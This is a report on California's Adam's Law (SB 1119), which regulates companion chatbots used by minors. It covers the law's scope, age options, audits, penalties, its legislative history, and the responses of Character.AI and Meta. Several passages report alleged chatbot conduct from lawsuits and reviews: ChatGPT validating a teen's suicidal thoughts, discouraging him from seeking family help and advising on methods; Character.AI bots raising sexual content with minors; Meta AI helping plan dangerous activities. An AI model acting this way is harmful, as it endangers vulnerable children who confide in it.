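# How Pinterest and other companies responded to Adam's Law, California's rules on companion chatbots for children

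## What Adam's Law requires and the choices it leaves companies

Adam's Law is a California statute on companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It sets out what the companies behind them owe to children, defined as everyone under 18. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119) on 10 September 2026, one of 13 bills on children's online safety that he signed that day. Most of its duties begin in 2027, but some companies had already closed chat to teenagers or built a separate version for them. Pinterest, the image-sharing service, endorsed the law on the day of the signing and pointed out that its assistant is open only to adults.

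### The Raine case and two earlier bills

The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that over several months the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill for legislators. The committee calls these claims allegations, but the bill's three authors say without that qualification that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT" in Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release on the bill's passage. Other families have also sued, and by 1 December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins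 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

California already had a companion chatbot law when the Legislature took up Adam's Law. Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to operators, roughly the companies that offer the chatbots. An operator must notify users of any age that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content; without one, the chatbot may not engage with users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) adds duties toward minors: the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. These duties apply only when the operator *knows* the user is a minor, so a company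 that never asked users' ages could largely avoid them.

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, as Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports. That bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. An industry coalition, whose arguments appear in California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), doubted that the maker of a general-purpose model could ever guarantee this. An answer about losing weight may help one user and encourage an eating disorder in another, and the model cannot distinguish between them unless the user mentions the disorder. On that view, the only safe way to comply would be to shut out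 everyone under 18.

Newsom gave much the same reason for the veto. He wrote that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that adolescents must learn to use AI safely because it will be everywhere when they grow up. He promised to work with the Legislature on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

That bill is Adam's Law, which Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 243, drafted with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It passed at the end of August 2026, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. It keeps much of AB 1064's list of harmful outputs but drops the standard that had worried Newsom. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator that admits children to take "reasonable measures to prevent" those outputs. An operator can meet that standard even if its chatbot occasionally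 fails, which would hardly have been possible under the old one.

### Which chatbots the law covers

The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The system must have a natural language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" as ways to meet those needs.

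Adam's Law uses "capable" to define which chatbots it covers, whereas AB 1064 used the word to set the standard a chatbot had to meet. Coverage therefore depends on what a system can do rather than on what its maker built it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a commentary for the law firm ZwillGen, read the definition as covering any system that can recall a user's past interactions and can meet the user's social needs when prompted to, whatever its intended purpose. They think the law is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more explicit, naming ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots because many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and can draw on earlier chats. A committee analysis does not bind a court, but it is decent evidence of what legislators thought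 they were voting on.

AB 1064 had used a different definition, taken from a New York law. It covered systems that retain information about the user, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could have argued that its chatbot was not covered by showing that it never starts a conversation about feelings, but that argument would not work under Adam's Law.

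The law excludes three kinds of bots. The first is bots used only for customer service, for a business's own operations, or for tasks such as productivity, research and technical help. The second is video game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or tend to stir emotions. A bank's help bot that answers questions about fees is clearly excluded. A help bot that will also talk to a customer about being lonely is harder to place, because it may no longer be used only for customer service. The statute does not define "social needs", so until a court or the Attorney General gives guidance, a company with a friendly general assistant cannot be sure whether the law covers it.

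Under Adam's Law, an operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Colleges that offer one only for educational settings are exempt, as are employers that offer one only to their own staff. The law sets no minimum size, so a start-up with a few hundred users has the same duties as OpenAI, except for audits.

### Three courses open to an operator

Section 21811, the law's age section, gives every operator three options. It can apply the child protections to all users, determine users' ages and let children in, or determine users' ages and keep children out. These options differ greatly in cost.

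**A company can establish users' ages and exclude children.** This option carries fewer duties because the law defines "operator" in an unusual way. For most of the law, the term covers only a company that allows child users once it has determined ages. A company that keeps children out is therefore exempt from the rules on risk assessments, child safety policies, product design and audits. It is still subject to the age and enforcement sections, and it must post on its website a high-level description of how it meets the age requirement and keep that description accurate. Eichen and Leong identify the same remaining obligations. SB 243's general duties, such as the suicide protocol, also continue to apply.

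The condition is that the company must establish its users' ages. The normal way to do this is with an age signal, the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store passes to an app. If no signal establishes a user's age, the company must use the standard in California's 2024 social media law. An "adults only" line in the terms of service is not enough, because the law requires the company to find out who is using the product.

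A company that **establishes ages and gives children a protected version** must meet all of the law's duties. Before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must carry out and document a risk assessment covering four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must then take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. A "substantial modification" includes any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. A company that changes the underlying model several times a year should therefore expect to do several assessments a year, although one assessment may cover a set of comparable chatbots. An assessment done for another law also counts if its scope and effect are substantially similar. Because the duty is triggered by a release,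 a chatbot that was on the market before the duty began needs no assessment until its maker materially changes it.

The company must also publish a child safety policy. The version that children use must have a crisis protocol, measures against harmful or manipulative replies, and default settings that only a parent can change, including no memory of earlier conversations and a cap on daily use. The law also restricts advertising to children and the use of their data. The company must give outsiders a way to report incidents and test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use its safety controls. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

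**Apply the child protections to everyone.** The company then doesn't have to determine ages, but its adult users get the same restrictions on replies and advertising as a 13-year-old. They also start with the same default settings, including the daily cap, and the operator may not change those settings until it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is not a child. Even then, it may change only the defaults. The limits on what the chatbot may say still apply, which rules out this option for any business that sells romantic role-play to adults. It could suit a homework helper or a recipe assistant, whose users come for ten minutes and would hardly notice the restrictions.

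A company on this course probably also has to meet the law's requirements for risk assessments and audits, because they apply to operators that let children in. However, the definition refers to an operator who allows child users "once age has been determined", and this company has not determined anyone's age. A lawyer could argue from those words that the requirements don't apply, but it would be risky for a company to plan its compliance around that argument.

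Newsom rejected AB 1064 because he feared that companies would respond by locking out everyone under 18. The bill he signed in its place still lets them do so, and exempts those that do from most of its duties. A company that wants teenage users now has a lawful way to keep them, but it must take on those duties. Companies that earn little from teenagers therefore have good reason to exclude them.

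### When the duties begin

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its new obligations come into force on 1 July 2027, according to Eichen and Leong. The law's sections on risk assessments, product design, record-keeping, advertising and data each state the July date. The age section states no date, so the ordinary rule for California statutes should govern it, and the duty to establish ages appears to apply from 1 January 2027. Eichen and Leong do not say this explicitly, but they treat age assurance separately from the duties they date to July. The January date also fits the 2024 social media law from which Adam's Law borrows its fallback standard. That law's age requirement begins on the same day, according to the bill analysis accompanying the California Legislature's record of the AB 1064 veto.

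| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect; the age duty appears to begin; SB 243's duties toward known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, child safety policies, protections for children, limits on advertising and data; the publishing duty for operators that exclude children; SB 243's annual reports to the state on crisis referrals |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first tests of safety controls with children and parents, and for the Attorney General to open a public complaint channel |
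| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first child safety audits of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue |

Because the law's sections become operative on different dates, it is unclear what an operator must do in the first half of 2027 if it chooses in January to apply the child protections to everyone. The age section refers the operator to protections in two other sections, which are not operative until July. The text could mean that the operator must apply them six months early or that it has nothing to apply yet.

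Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and the deletion, like the age section, has no delayed start date. As written, California's companion chatbot law will therefore stop requiring the three-hour break reminder and the measures against sexually explicit material on 1 January 2027, six months before the stronger replacement rules start on 1 July. This gap looks like a drafting error. The suicide protocol and the notice for users who might mistake the chatbot for a person will still be required. A company would be foolish to remove its safeguards for those six months, with lawsuits pending across the industry.

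### Audits

A child safety audit is an independent check on whether an operator that admits children complies with the law. The first is due by 1 January 2029 or, for a chatbot that comes to market later, before its public release, and others follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification whose risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator makes that assessment itself, and it may have a motive to find no increase, because finding one means paying for an audit and waiting for the result.

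The auditor must have access to all documentation reasonably needed for the audit. Most of the auditor's findings will not be public. The operator must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the report and post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the report itself only "for cause", possibly with redactions, and must keep it confidential.

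Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption depends on revenue, not on how many children use the chatbot or how intensely they use it. A small firm whose companion app is very popular with 14-year-olds could therefore go without an audit for five years after the law takes effect, while a very large retailer would have to pay for one even if its chatbot was little used.

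SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. The first applies if AB 1405, a bill to create a state register of AI auditors, fails to become law. The second applies if AB 1405 becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. The second version applies because Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, a day before he signed Adam's Law, as CIO Dive reported. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the bill as chapter 178 of that year's statutes.

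The first version has its own rules on the auditor's independence, including a ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result, and it requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The second version contains none of this and relies on AB 1405, which sets standards of independence for registered auditors and requires a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed its provisions. The official digest at the head of SB 1119 still mentions the perjury clause, so anyone who reads only the digest will be misled.

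The first child safety audits may take place before the state has a register of auditors. AB 1405 gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, and only from that day does it forbid unregistered people to carry out the audits it covers. The first audits of existing chatbots are due on or before the same day, so most operators will presumably want to finish theirs in 2028. Adam's Law does define a child safety audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", but the detailed rules on independence may not yet apply to anyone carrying out those first audits.

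### Penalties and private suits

The Attorney General and certain other public prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing the law. They can sue for civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional one. If a company negligently failed to switch off conversational memory for 10,000 children, a court could impose up to $50 million in penalties, or up to $150 million if the failure was intentional. A second violation involving the same children, such as a missing crisis protocol, could double either maximum.

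These are maximums, and a court may impose far less. The total also depends on who counts as an "affected" child, which the law doesn't define and prosecutors and companies will no doubt dispute. Suppose the company's time limit fails, and only 1,000 of the 10,000 children ever chat long enough to reach it. The maximum penalty for negligence would be $50 million if every child with an account is affected, but $5 million if only those 1,000 are.

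Families can also sue, within narrower limits. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can seek damages, legal costs and a court order against the operator. The harm must result from a breach of one of these design duties: the crisis protocol, the usage safeguards, the parental defaults, the notices that the chatbot is AI, or the measures against harmful replies. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Under SB 243, by contrast, anyone injured by a violation can recover at least $1,000 per violation without proving a loss of that size. Adam's Law removes the duties toward known minors from SB 243, so families lose that minimum for breaches of those duties.

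Private suits give companies another reason to keep children out, because the design duties bind only operators that permit children to use the chatbot. A company with an effective adults-only rule cannot breach those duties, and if a 15-year-old gets past its age check, the family has no claim under this part of the law. Prosecutors could still pursue the company if the check did not meet the requirements of the law's age section. If the check was so weak that children could easily get past it, the family's lawyers would argue that the company had in practice permitted children to use the chatbot.

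No company can fully protect itself from legal liability this way, because Adam's Law adds to the duties and remedies in other laws without replacing any of them. The Raines had already sued OpenAI when Newsom signed SB 243, the first of the two chatbot laws.

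## Companies that closed companion chat to teenagers

Character.AI and Meta closed companion chat to teenagers months before the Legislature passed Adam's Law. Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters, many of them made by other users, announced its ban on 29 October 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters in January 2026. Both companies could have expected a new chatbot bill, because Newsom had promised in October 2025 to work on one. Both were also dealing with lawsuits, regulators and bad press.

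### Character.AI's ban

The ban covers what the company calls "open-ended" chat, in which a user picks a character and talks to it about almost anything. Fortune (2025) reported that users under 18 would lose access by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and for less as the date approached. The company seems to have kept to its timetable, since eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says under-18s could no longer chat this way from 25 November 2025.

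Character.AI kept part of its service open to minors. It said it was building an under-18 version in which they could make videos, stories and streams with characters. They could also still generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the change affected about 2 million people, or 10% of 20 million users. If that figure relies on the ages users gave when they signed up, the real number is higher.

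The company gave recent news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. The questions included what teenagers might see in a chat and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly", as Futurism quotes the company. If the conversation itself is the problem, a better filter won't solve it, and the company has to shorten the conversations or end them. Adam's Law reflects a more hopeful view, since it lets children keep talking to a companion chatbot within limits.

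Futurism also noted that the company's post did not mention the lawsuits against it or cite any of its own safety research. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", and declined to discuss the lawsuits.

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes two of the families behind those suits. Juliana Montoya, from Colorado, was 13 when she began using Character.AI's chatbots, and she died by suicide in November 2023. Logs on her phone showed that the bots had brought up sexual content she had not asked for, and that she had at first asked them to stop. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, at 14, after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that, his parents allege, exploited and sexually groomed him. Character.AI settled with both families in January 2026.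 Google, which has close ties to the company, also agreed to settle, according to a headline of 8 January in The American Bazaar. The settlements came about six weeks after the ban took effect, so no jury will decide what the chatbots did in these two cases.

SB 243 probably played a smaller part in Character.AI's decision. Newsom signed it 16 days before the company's announcement, and the company may well have considered it. But SB 243 required little of a company that knew it had minors among its users, and Character.AI could have complied without closing chat to teenagers. AB 1064, which might have forced it to do so, had already failed. The lawsuits are a better explanation, because each new teenage user could lead to a new claim, and no California statute then in prospect would have protected the company from a claim for negligence.

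Character.AI seems to have made no public statement about Adam's Law since Newsom signed it, and there is no known change to its ban since then. The company has little reason to change the ban, because an operator that determines users' ages and keeps children out avoids most of the law's new duties. Character.AI adopted that policy more than a year before the law takes effect.

Whether it qualifies could depend on what the under-18 version lets users do. Making a video with a character is hardly a conversation. But if a 15-year-old can type to a character in a story, and the character replies and continues the conversation the next day, a prosecutor could argue that the company still offers children a companion chatbot. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so calling it a "story" would not settle whether it qualifies.

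### Meta's pause

In May 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Meta about sexual role-play by its AI personas. *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role Playing Feature* (2025), a press release from the Alabama attorney general's office, quotes the letter. According to recent press reports cited in the letter, several personas made by Meta engaged in sexual scenarios, as did the "vast majority" of those made by users, which Meta had approved and recommended as popular.

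In August 2025, Reuters reported that some of Meta's AI characters had held romantic conversations with underage users, and Meta overhauled its policies in response, according to eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls*. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into Meta and five other companies, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*.

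Meta first responded by announcing more controls for parents. On 17 October, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to switch off their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics came up. The controls would arrive early in 2026, on Instagram first. Mosseri and Wang said teenagers could already chat with only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

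Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters before it gave parents the controls. It announced the suspension on 23 January 2026 in an update to the same post, saying that access would stop worldwide in the coming weeks until a new version was ready. The suspension would apply to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday, and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction software classified as teenagers.

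Meta said it was building better characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to those. This is a weak reason for closing the old ones, since companies routinely keep a product running while they build its successor. The planned characters also didn't sound very different. According to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report, they would give age-appropriate answers and keep to education, sport and hobbies. Meta had described the existing characters in much the same way three months earlier.

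Another possible explanation for the pause is the trials Meta was about to face. Meta announced the pause a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles, with TikTok and YouTube, over harm to children, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) pointed out. A second trial, in a child safety suit by New Mexico's attorney general, was due to start early in February. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its AI chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), which also mentions investigations by the FTC and the Texas attorney general. The dates don't prove a motive, but Meta had an obvious interest in being able to tell both courts that teenagers no longer had access to the characters.

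Teenagers kept access to the general Meta AI assistant, and Meta's later changes have been to that product. In April 2026, Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers ask the AI about inside its apps. In July, it added alerts for parents when a teenager talks to the AI about suicide or self-harm, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*. On 5 October, it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics from the past seven days, but not the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

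The characters still appear to be closed to teenagers. Meta's post, last updated in April 2026, does not announce their return, and the October controls were for the assistant. Meta released those controls less than four weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law, but did not mention the law in the statements that Hutchinson quotes. The controls continue a programme that Meta had announced a year earlier, so the law is unlikely to have prompted them.

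### What could stop Meta from reopening its characters

Meta paused the characters voluntarily and can bring them back. So far only New Mexico has obtained a court order that would limit what they could then say to minors. A jury there found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and on 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered safety measures, including restrictions on AI chatbots. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, described the restrictions as "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The order applies only in New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline, and the company has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

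Later that month Meta reached a much larger settlement with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists its main terms, including a two-hour daily limit, a block on night-time use and a ban on cosmetic surgery filters for users under 18. The list does not include AI characters. Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped the national deal would match New Mexico's protections, and he was already drafting a state bill on chatbots.

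Unlike the settlement, Adam's Law will impose design duties on Meta's characters if the company brings them back for teenagers in California. Those duties start on 1 July 2027. Meta has a small incentive to release the characters before that date, because any released in June 2027 would need no risk assessment until Meta next changed them materially.

Keeping its characters closed to teenagers would not exempt Meta from the law either. The legislators' analysis treated ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, and a Meta assistant that chats in a friendly way and remembers earlier conversations would be hard to distinguish from them. As long as teenagers can use that assistant, Meta probably has to meet all of the law's duties for it. To get the exemption that Character.AI may have, Meta would have to close the assistant to teenagers too, and its work on parental controls suggests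 it doesn't plan to.

### The case against shutting teenagers out

One objection is that a ban takes something useful from many teenagers to protect a few. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* argues that a single rule for all young people is a poor fit because most have positive experiences with chatbots. The article cites a survey in which teenagers with fewer social connections were the most likely to turn to bots for company, which suggests a ban would be hardest on them.

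The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, made a related complaint about the Meta settlement. Kate Ruane, who directs its work on free expression, told Gioino that the deal would limit all children's access "regardless of their individual needs". She was talking about social media, where parents can lift most of the settlement's limits, so her objection applies more strongly to a ban they can't lift.

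However, the same evidence can support the ban. ConnectSafely also describes a study that followed nearly a thousand ChatGPT users. Few of them engaged with it emotionally, but those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This is a correlation, and lonely people may simply chat more. Even so, companions may be most likely to harm the isolated teenagers who would miss them most.

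Juliana Montoya confided in one Character.AI chatbot about severe mental health problems. A ban would seem to remove this kind of support, but her mother told NPR that the problems came largely from shame over what had happened with another chatbot on the same service. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, concludes in its rating, *Character.AI*, that nobody under 18 should use the product, even with its guardrails for teenagers.

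Teenagers who lose access to companion characters can still get help from AI. They can use Meta's assistant or ChatGPT, for which OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. But a general assistant is not automatically safer. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI failed when teenagers were most vulnerable, and that it took part in planning dangerous activities. That assessment covered both the assistant and the characters, at a time when teenagers could use both. It is little guide to the controls Meta has added since, but it gives reason to doubt that the assistant Meta kept open to teenagers is harmless.

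A second objection is that teenagers will go elsewhere. More than 70% of teenagers have used AI companions and half use them regularly, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by Fortune (2025). The United States has a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so that would be about 10 million regular users. Character.AI's ban affected about 2 million accounts worldwide. Even if all of them belonged to American teenagers, most regular users had been using other products, which stayed open.

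Some teenagers will also stay on these services by passing as adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's age checks the day after the announcement. ParentsTogether, a parents' group that had campaigned against Character.AI, welcomed the ban but complained that the company had not made clear how it would enforce it. Gioino notes that children have fooled age-estimation software elsewhere by drawing facial hair on their faces. Some critics of bans should worry about this more than they do, because a 15-year-old who passes as 18 gets the adult product without the protections of a teen version, and can end up worse off than if there were no ban.

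Adam's Law partly addresses the second objection. When Character.AI acted alone in 2025, less careful rivals were free to take in the teenagers it turned away. From 2027, any rival, however small, that offers a companion chatbot in California will have to establish its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The Attorney General will still have to find violators, and may not pursue obscure apps run from abroad first.

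Usage surveys cannot show how many teenagers actually moved to such apps, because they count who talks to companions and don't follow people who have been cut off. A useful study would track the same teenagers from before 25 November 2025 until some months afterwards, and compare them with teenagers whose chatbots stayed open. It would record where they went and whether they felt more or less lonely. Character.AI could provide part of the answer by reporting from its own records how many under-18 accounts took up the new features, how many became inactive, and how many people came back with an earlier date of birth.

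## What companies asked for while the bill was written

When Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026, it contained only a statement that the Legislature intended to pass a law on chatbots and children's safety. The first detailed text followed on 25 March, and lawmakers amended it four times before the Legislature passed it on 31 August. Most of the changes made it easier for companies to comply. Lawmakers made audits less frequent, narrowed families' right to sue and exempted services from most of the duties if they bar children. But they kept the time limits and the definition that covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

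It is harder to establish who asked for what. Trade groups put their objections in writing, and committee staff summarised them, but the big AI companies negotiated in private, so their influence can often only be inferred.

### OpenAI's ballot measure

In 2025 OpenAI opposed state AI laws in general, arguing that they would cause confusion and burden AI companies (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Chris Lehane, a senior policy executive at the company, wrote approvingly of proposals in Congress for a moratorium on such laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to a political fund that opposed state AI laws.

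Common Sense Media, then on the other side, had sponsored AB 1064 and blamed its veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It and OpenAI then each proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, which California's voters could have passed without the Legislature. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). The joint measure would have required age assurance, given parents control over their children's use and banned advertising aimed at children, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

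Other child safety advocates and civil society groups disliked both the measure and how it came about. In March they published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold.

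SB 1119 nevertheless built on the measure's framework, according to the committee. The measure already covered age assurance, risk assessments, audits, privacy and harmful content. OpenAI had therefore helped shape the bill before anyone negotiated its wording, and this is the best-documented example of a single company's influence on the law.

### How four provisions changed

Legislative staff described successive versions of the bill for the committees that heard it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) covers the March text with the changes agreed in April, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) covers the 28 April version, and the Assembly privacy committee's analysis covers the 25 June version.

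| Provision | March and April | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year | Every year | Every two years; smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Memory | Chats deleted within 48 hours by default | Same, unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default, with exceptions |
| Time limits | Limits by default | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per session, two hours a day |
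| Who is an operator | Anyone offering a companion chatbot in California | Same, except certain colleges and employers | As in June, but most duties apply only to operators that admit children |

Under the June text, an operator would have needed its first audit within 180 days of new state regulations, which were due by January 2028, and could have faced five audits by the end of 2032. The final text reduces that to two for a large operator, plus any required because of a riskier new release.

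The documented request for a two-year audit cycle came from Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that otherwise wanted a broader bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to any mandatory audits and pointed out that legislators had removed them from SB 243 the year before. The two-year cycle may have been a compromise between those positions, but no public document establishes that.

Other changes to the audits match written requests more closely. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the Legislature, not the Attorney General, to define what the audits were for, and the final text specifies what they cover. TechNet objected to giving full audit reports to the Attorney General, who will instead receive a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. Legislators also dropped an annual public report on the audits and a plan to let researchers study the data,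 both of which would have helped outsiders judge whether the law works. The committee's summary of the industry's objections does not include either provision.

The companies won almost no concessions on time limits. TechNet argued that a companion app and an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork should not have the same cap. The final text kept both caps, which a parent can change, and tightened the rule on push notifications. Earlier versions blocked notifications by default only at night and during school hours, but the final text blocks them at all times unless a parent allows them.

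### Registered supporters and opponents

By 1 July, ten organisations had registered their support with the Assembly privacy committee. They were:

- Alameda County Office of Education
- California Initiative for Technology & Democracy
- Center for AI and Digital Policy
- Children Now
- Common Sense Media
- Encode
- Los Angeles Unified School District
- Mothers Against Media Addiction
- Project Liberty
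- Transparency Coalition.ai

Two more, Bright Light Strategies and the California Catholic Conference, had appeared on the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's list in June. That list also named six groups that would support the bill if it was amended: the teachers' union CFT, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Consumer Attorneys of California, Meridian Governance, Oakland Privacy and Parent Collective. The Children's Advocacy Institute had opposed the bill in April, as had the trade groups, but it wanted a stronger bill while they wanted a weaker one.

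The two lists name only 18 organisations, even counting the conditional supporters, so the figure of 250 supporting organisations cannot come from them. A count that high would have to include groups that joined after July or signed a letter elsewhere.

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, opposed the bill. Seven other groups opposed it unless it was amended: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Software Information Industry Association, the Civil Justice Association of California, the Insights Association and the state's society of accountants. No AI company appears on either list under its own name. Companies can leave public objections to their trade groups while negotiating separately, and a trade group's letter does not show what each member wanted.

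### The trade groups' objections and the authors' answers

Lawmakers changed the text to address many of the objections. The chamber's coalition called annual risk assessments too prescriptive, and the final law requires one only before a new or substantially modified chatbot is released. The coalition also pointed out that the bill banned any use of a child's personal information that it did not expressly authorise, but did not authorise any uses. The final text lists permitted uses, such as providing a service the child has asked for.

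Start-ups won a partial concession on audits. The American Innovators Network argued that qualified auditors were scarce and that only large platforms could afford them. Adam's Law addresses that complaint by exempting operators from audits if their revenue is under $500 million, a threshold that also covers companies far larger than a typical start-up. Small firms must still carry out risk assessments if they admit children.

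The June text banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning replies that try to keep users engaged by validating them to a degree likely to impair their judgement. The coalition found this subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct. The revised text instead banned "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which is only a little clearer. It also barred chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. Those additions partly meet the request from CFT, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective for a ban on simulated intimacy.

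TechNet complained that SB 243 and the new bill would subject operators to two overlapping sets of rules for minors. Committee staff suggested that Padilla align them, and a later amendment deleted SB 243's duties toward known minors. That deletion creates the six-month gap in early 2027. TechNet had asked for consistent rules, and nothing suggests that it asked for a gap.

Several objections failed. The coalition said the standard of severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in age and resilience. The standard stayed in the bill, as did the ban on attempts to diagnose or treat a child, with an exception for regulated medical devices. The American Innovators Network warned that the sycophancy rule might violate the First Amendment. Committee staff replied that courts had not settled whether AI output is protected speech, and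 that the bill mostly targeted content for which a human adult would probably be liable.

TechNet's most important unsuccessful objection was that the definition taken from SB 243 "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". Lawmakers left the definition unchanged. TechNet, the industry's trade group, therefore read the definition much as the committee did. A company that later claims its general assistant falls outside the law will have to explain why TechNet read the definition differently.

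### The last amendments and OpenAI's endorsement

The legislators who wrote the bill made their final changes on Friday 28 August, three days before it passed. A marked-up copy from CalMatters (2026) shows that they removed a general duty, included in an earlier summer version, to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. They also removed families' express right to seek punitive damages, which TechNet had included in its objections to the bill's enforcement provisions.

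Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak with Governor Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Gizmodo said Altman's role in the amendments was unclear.

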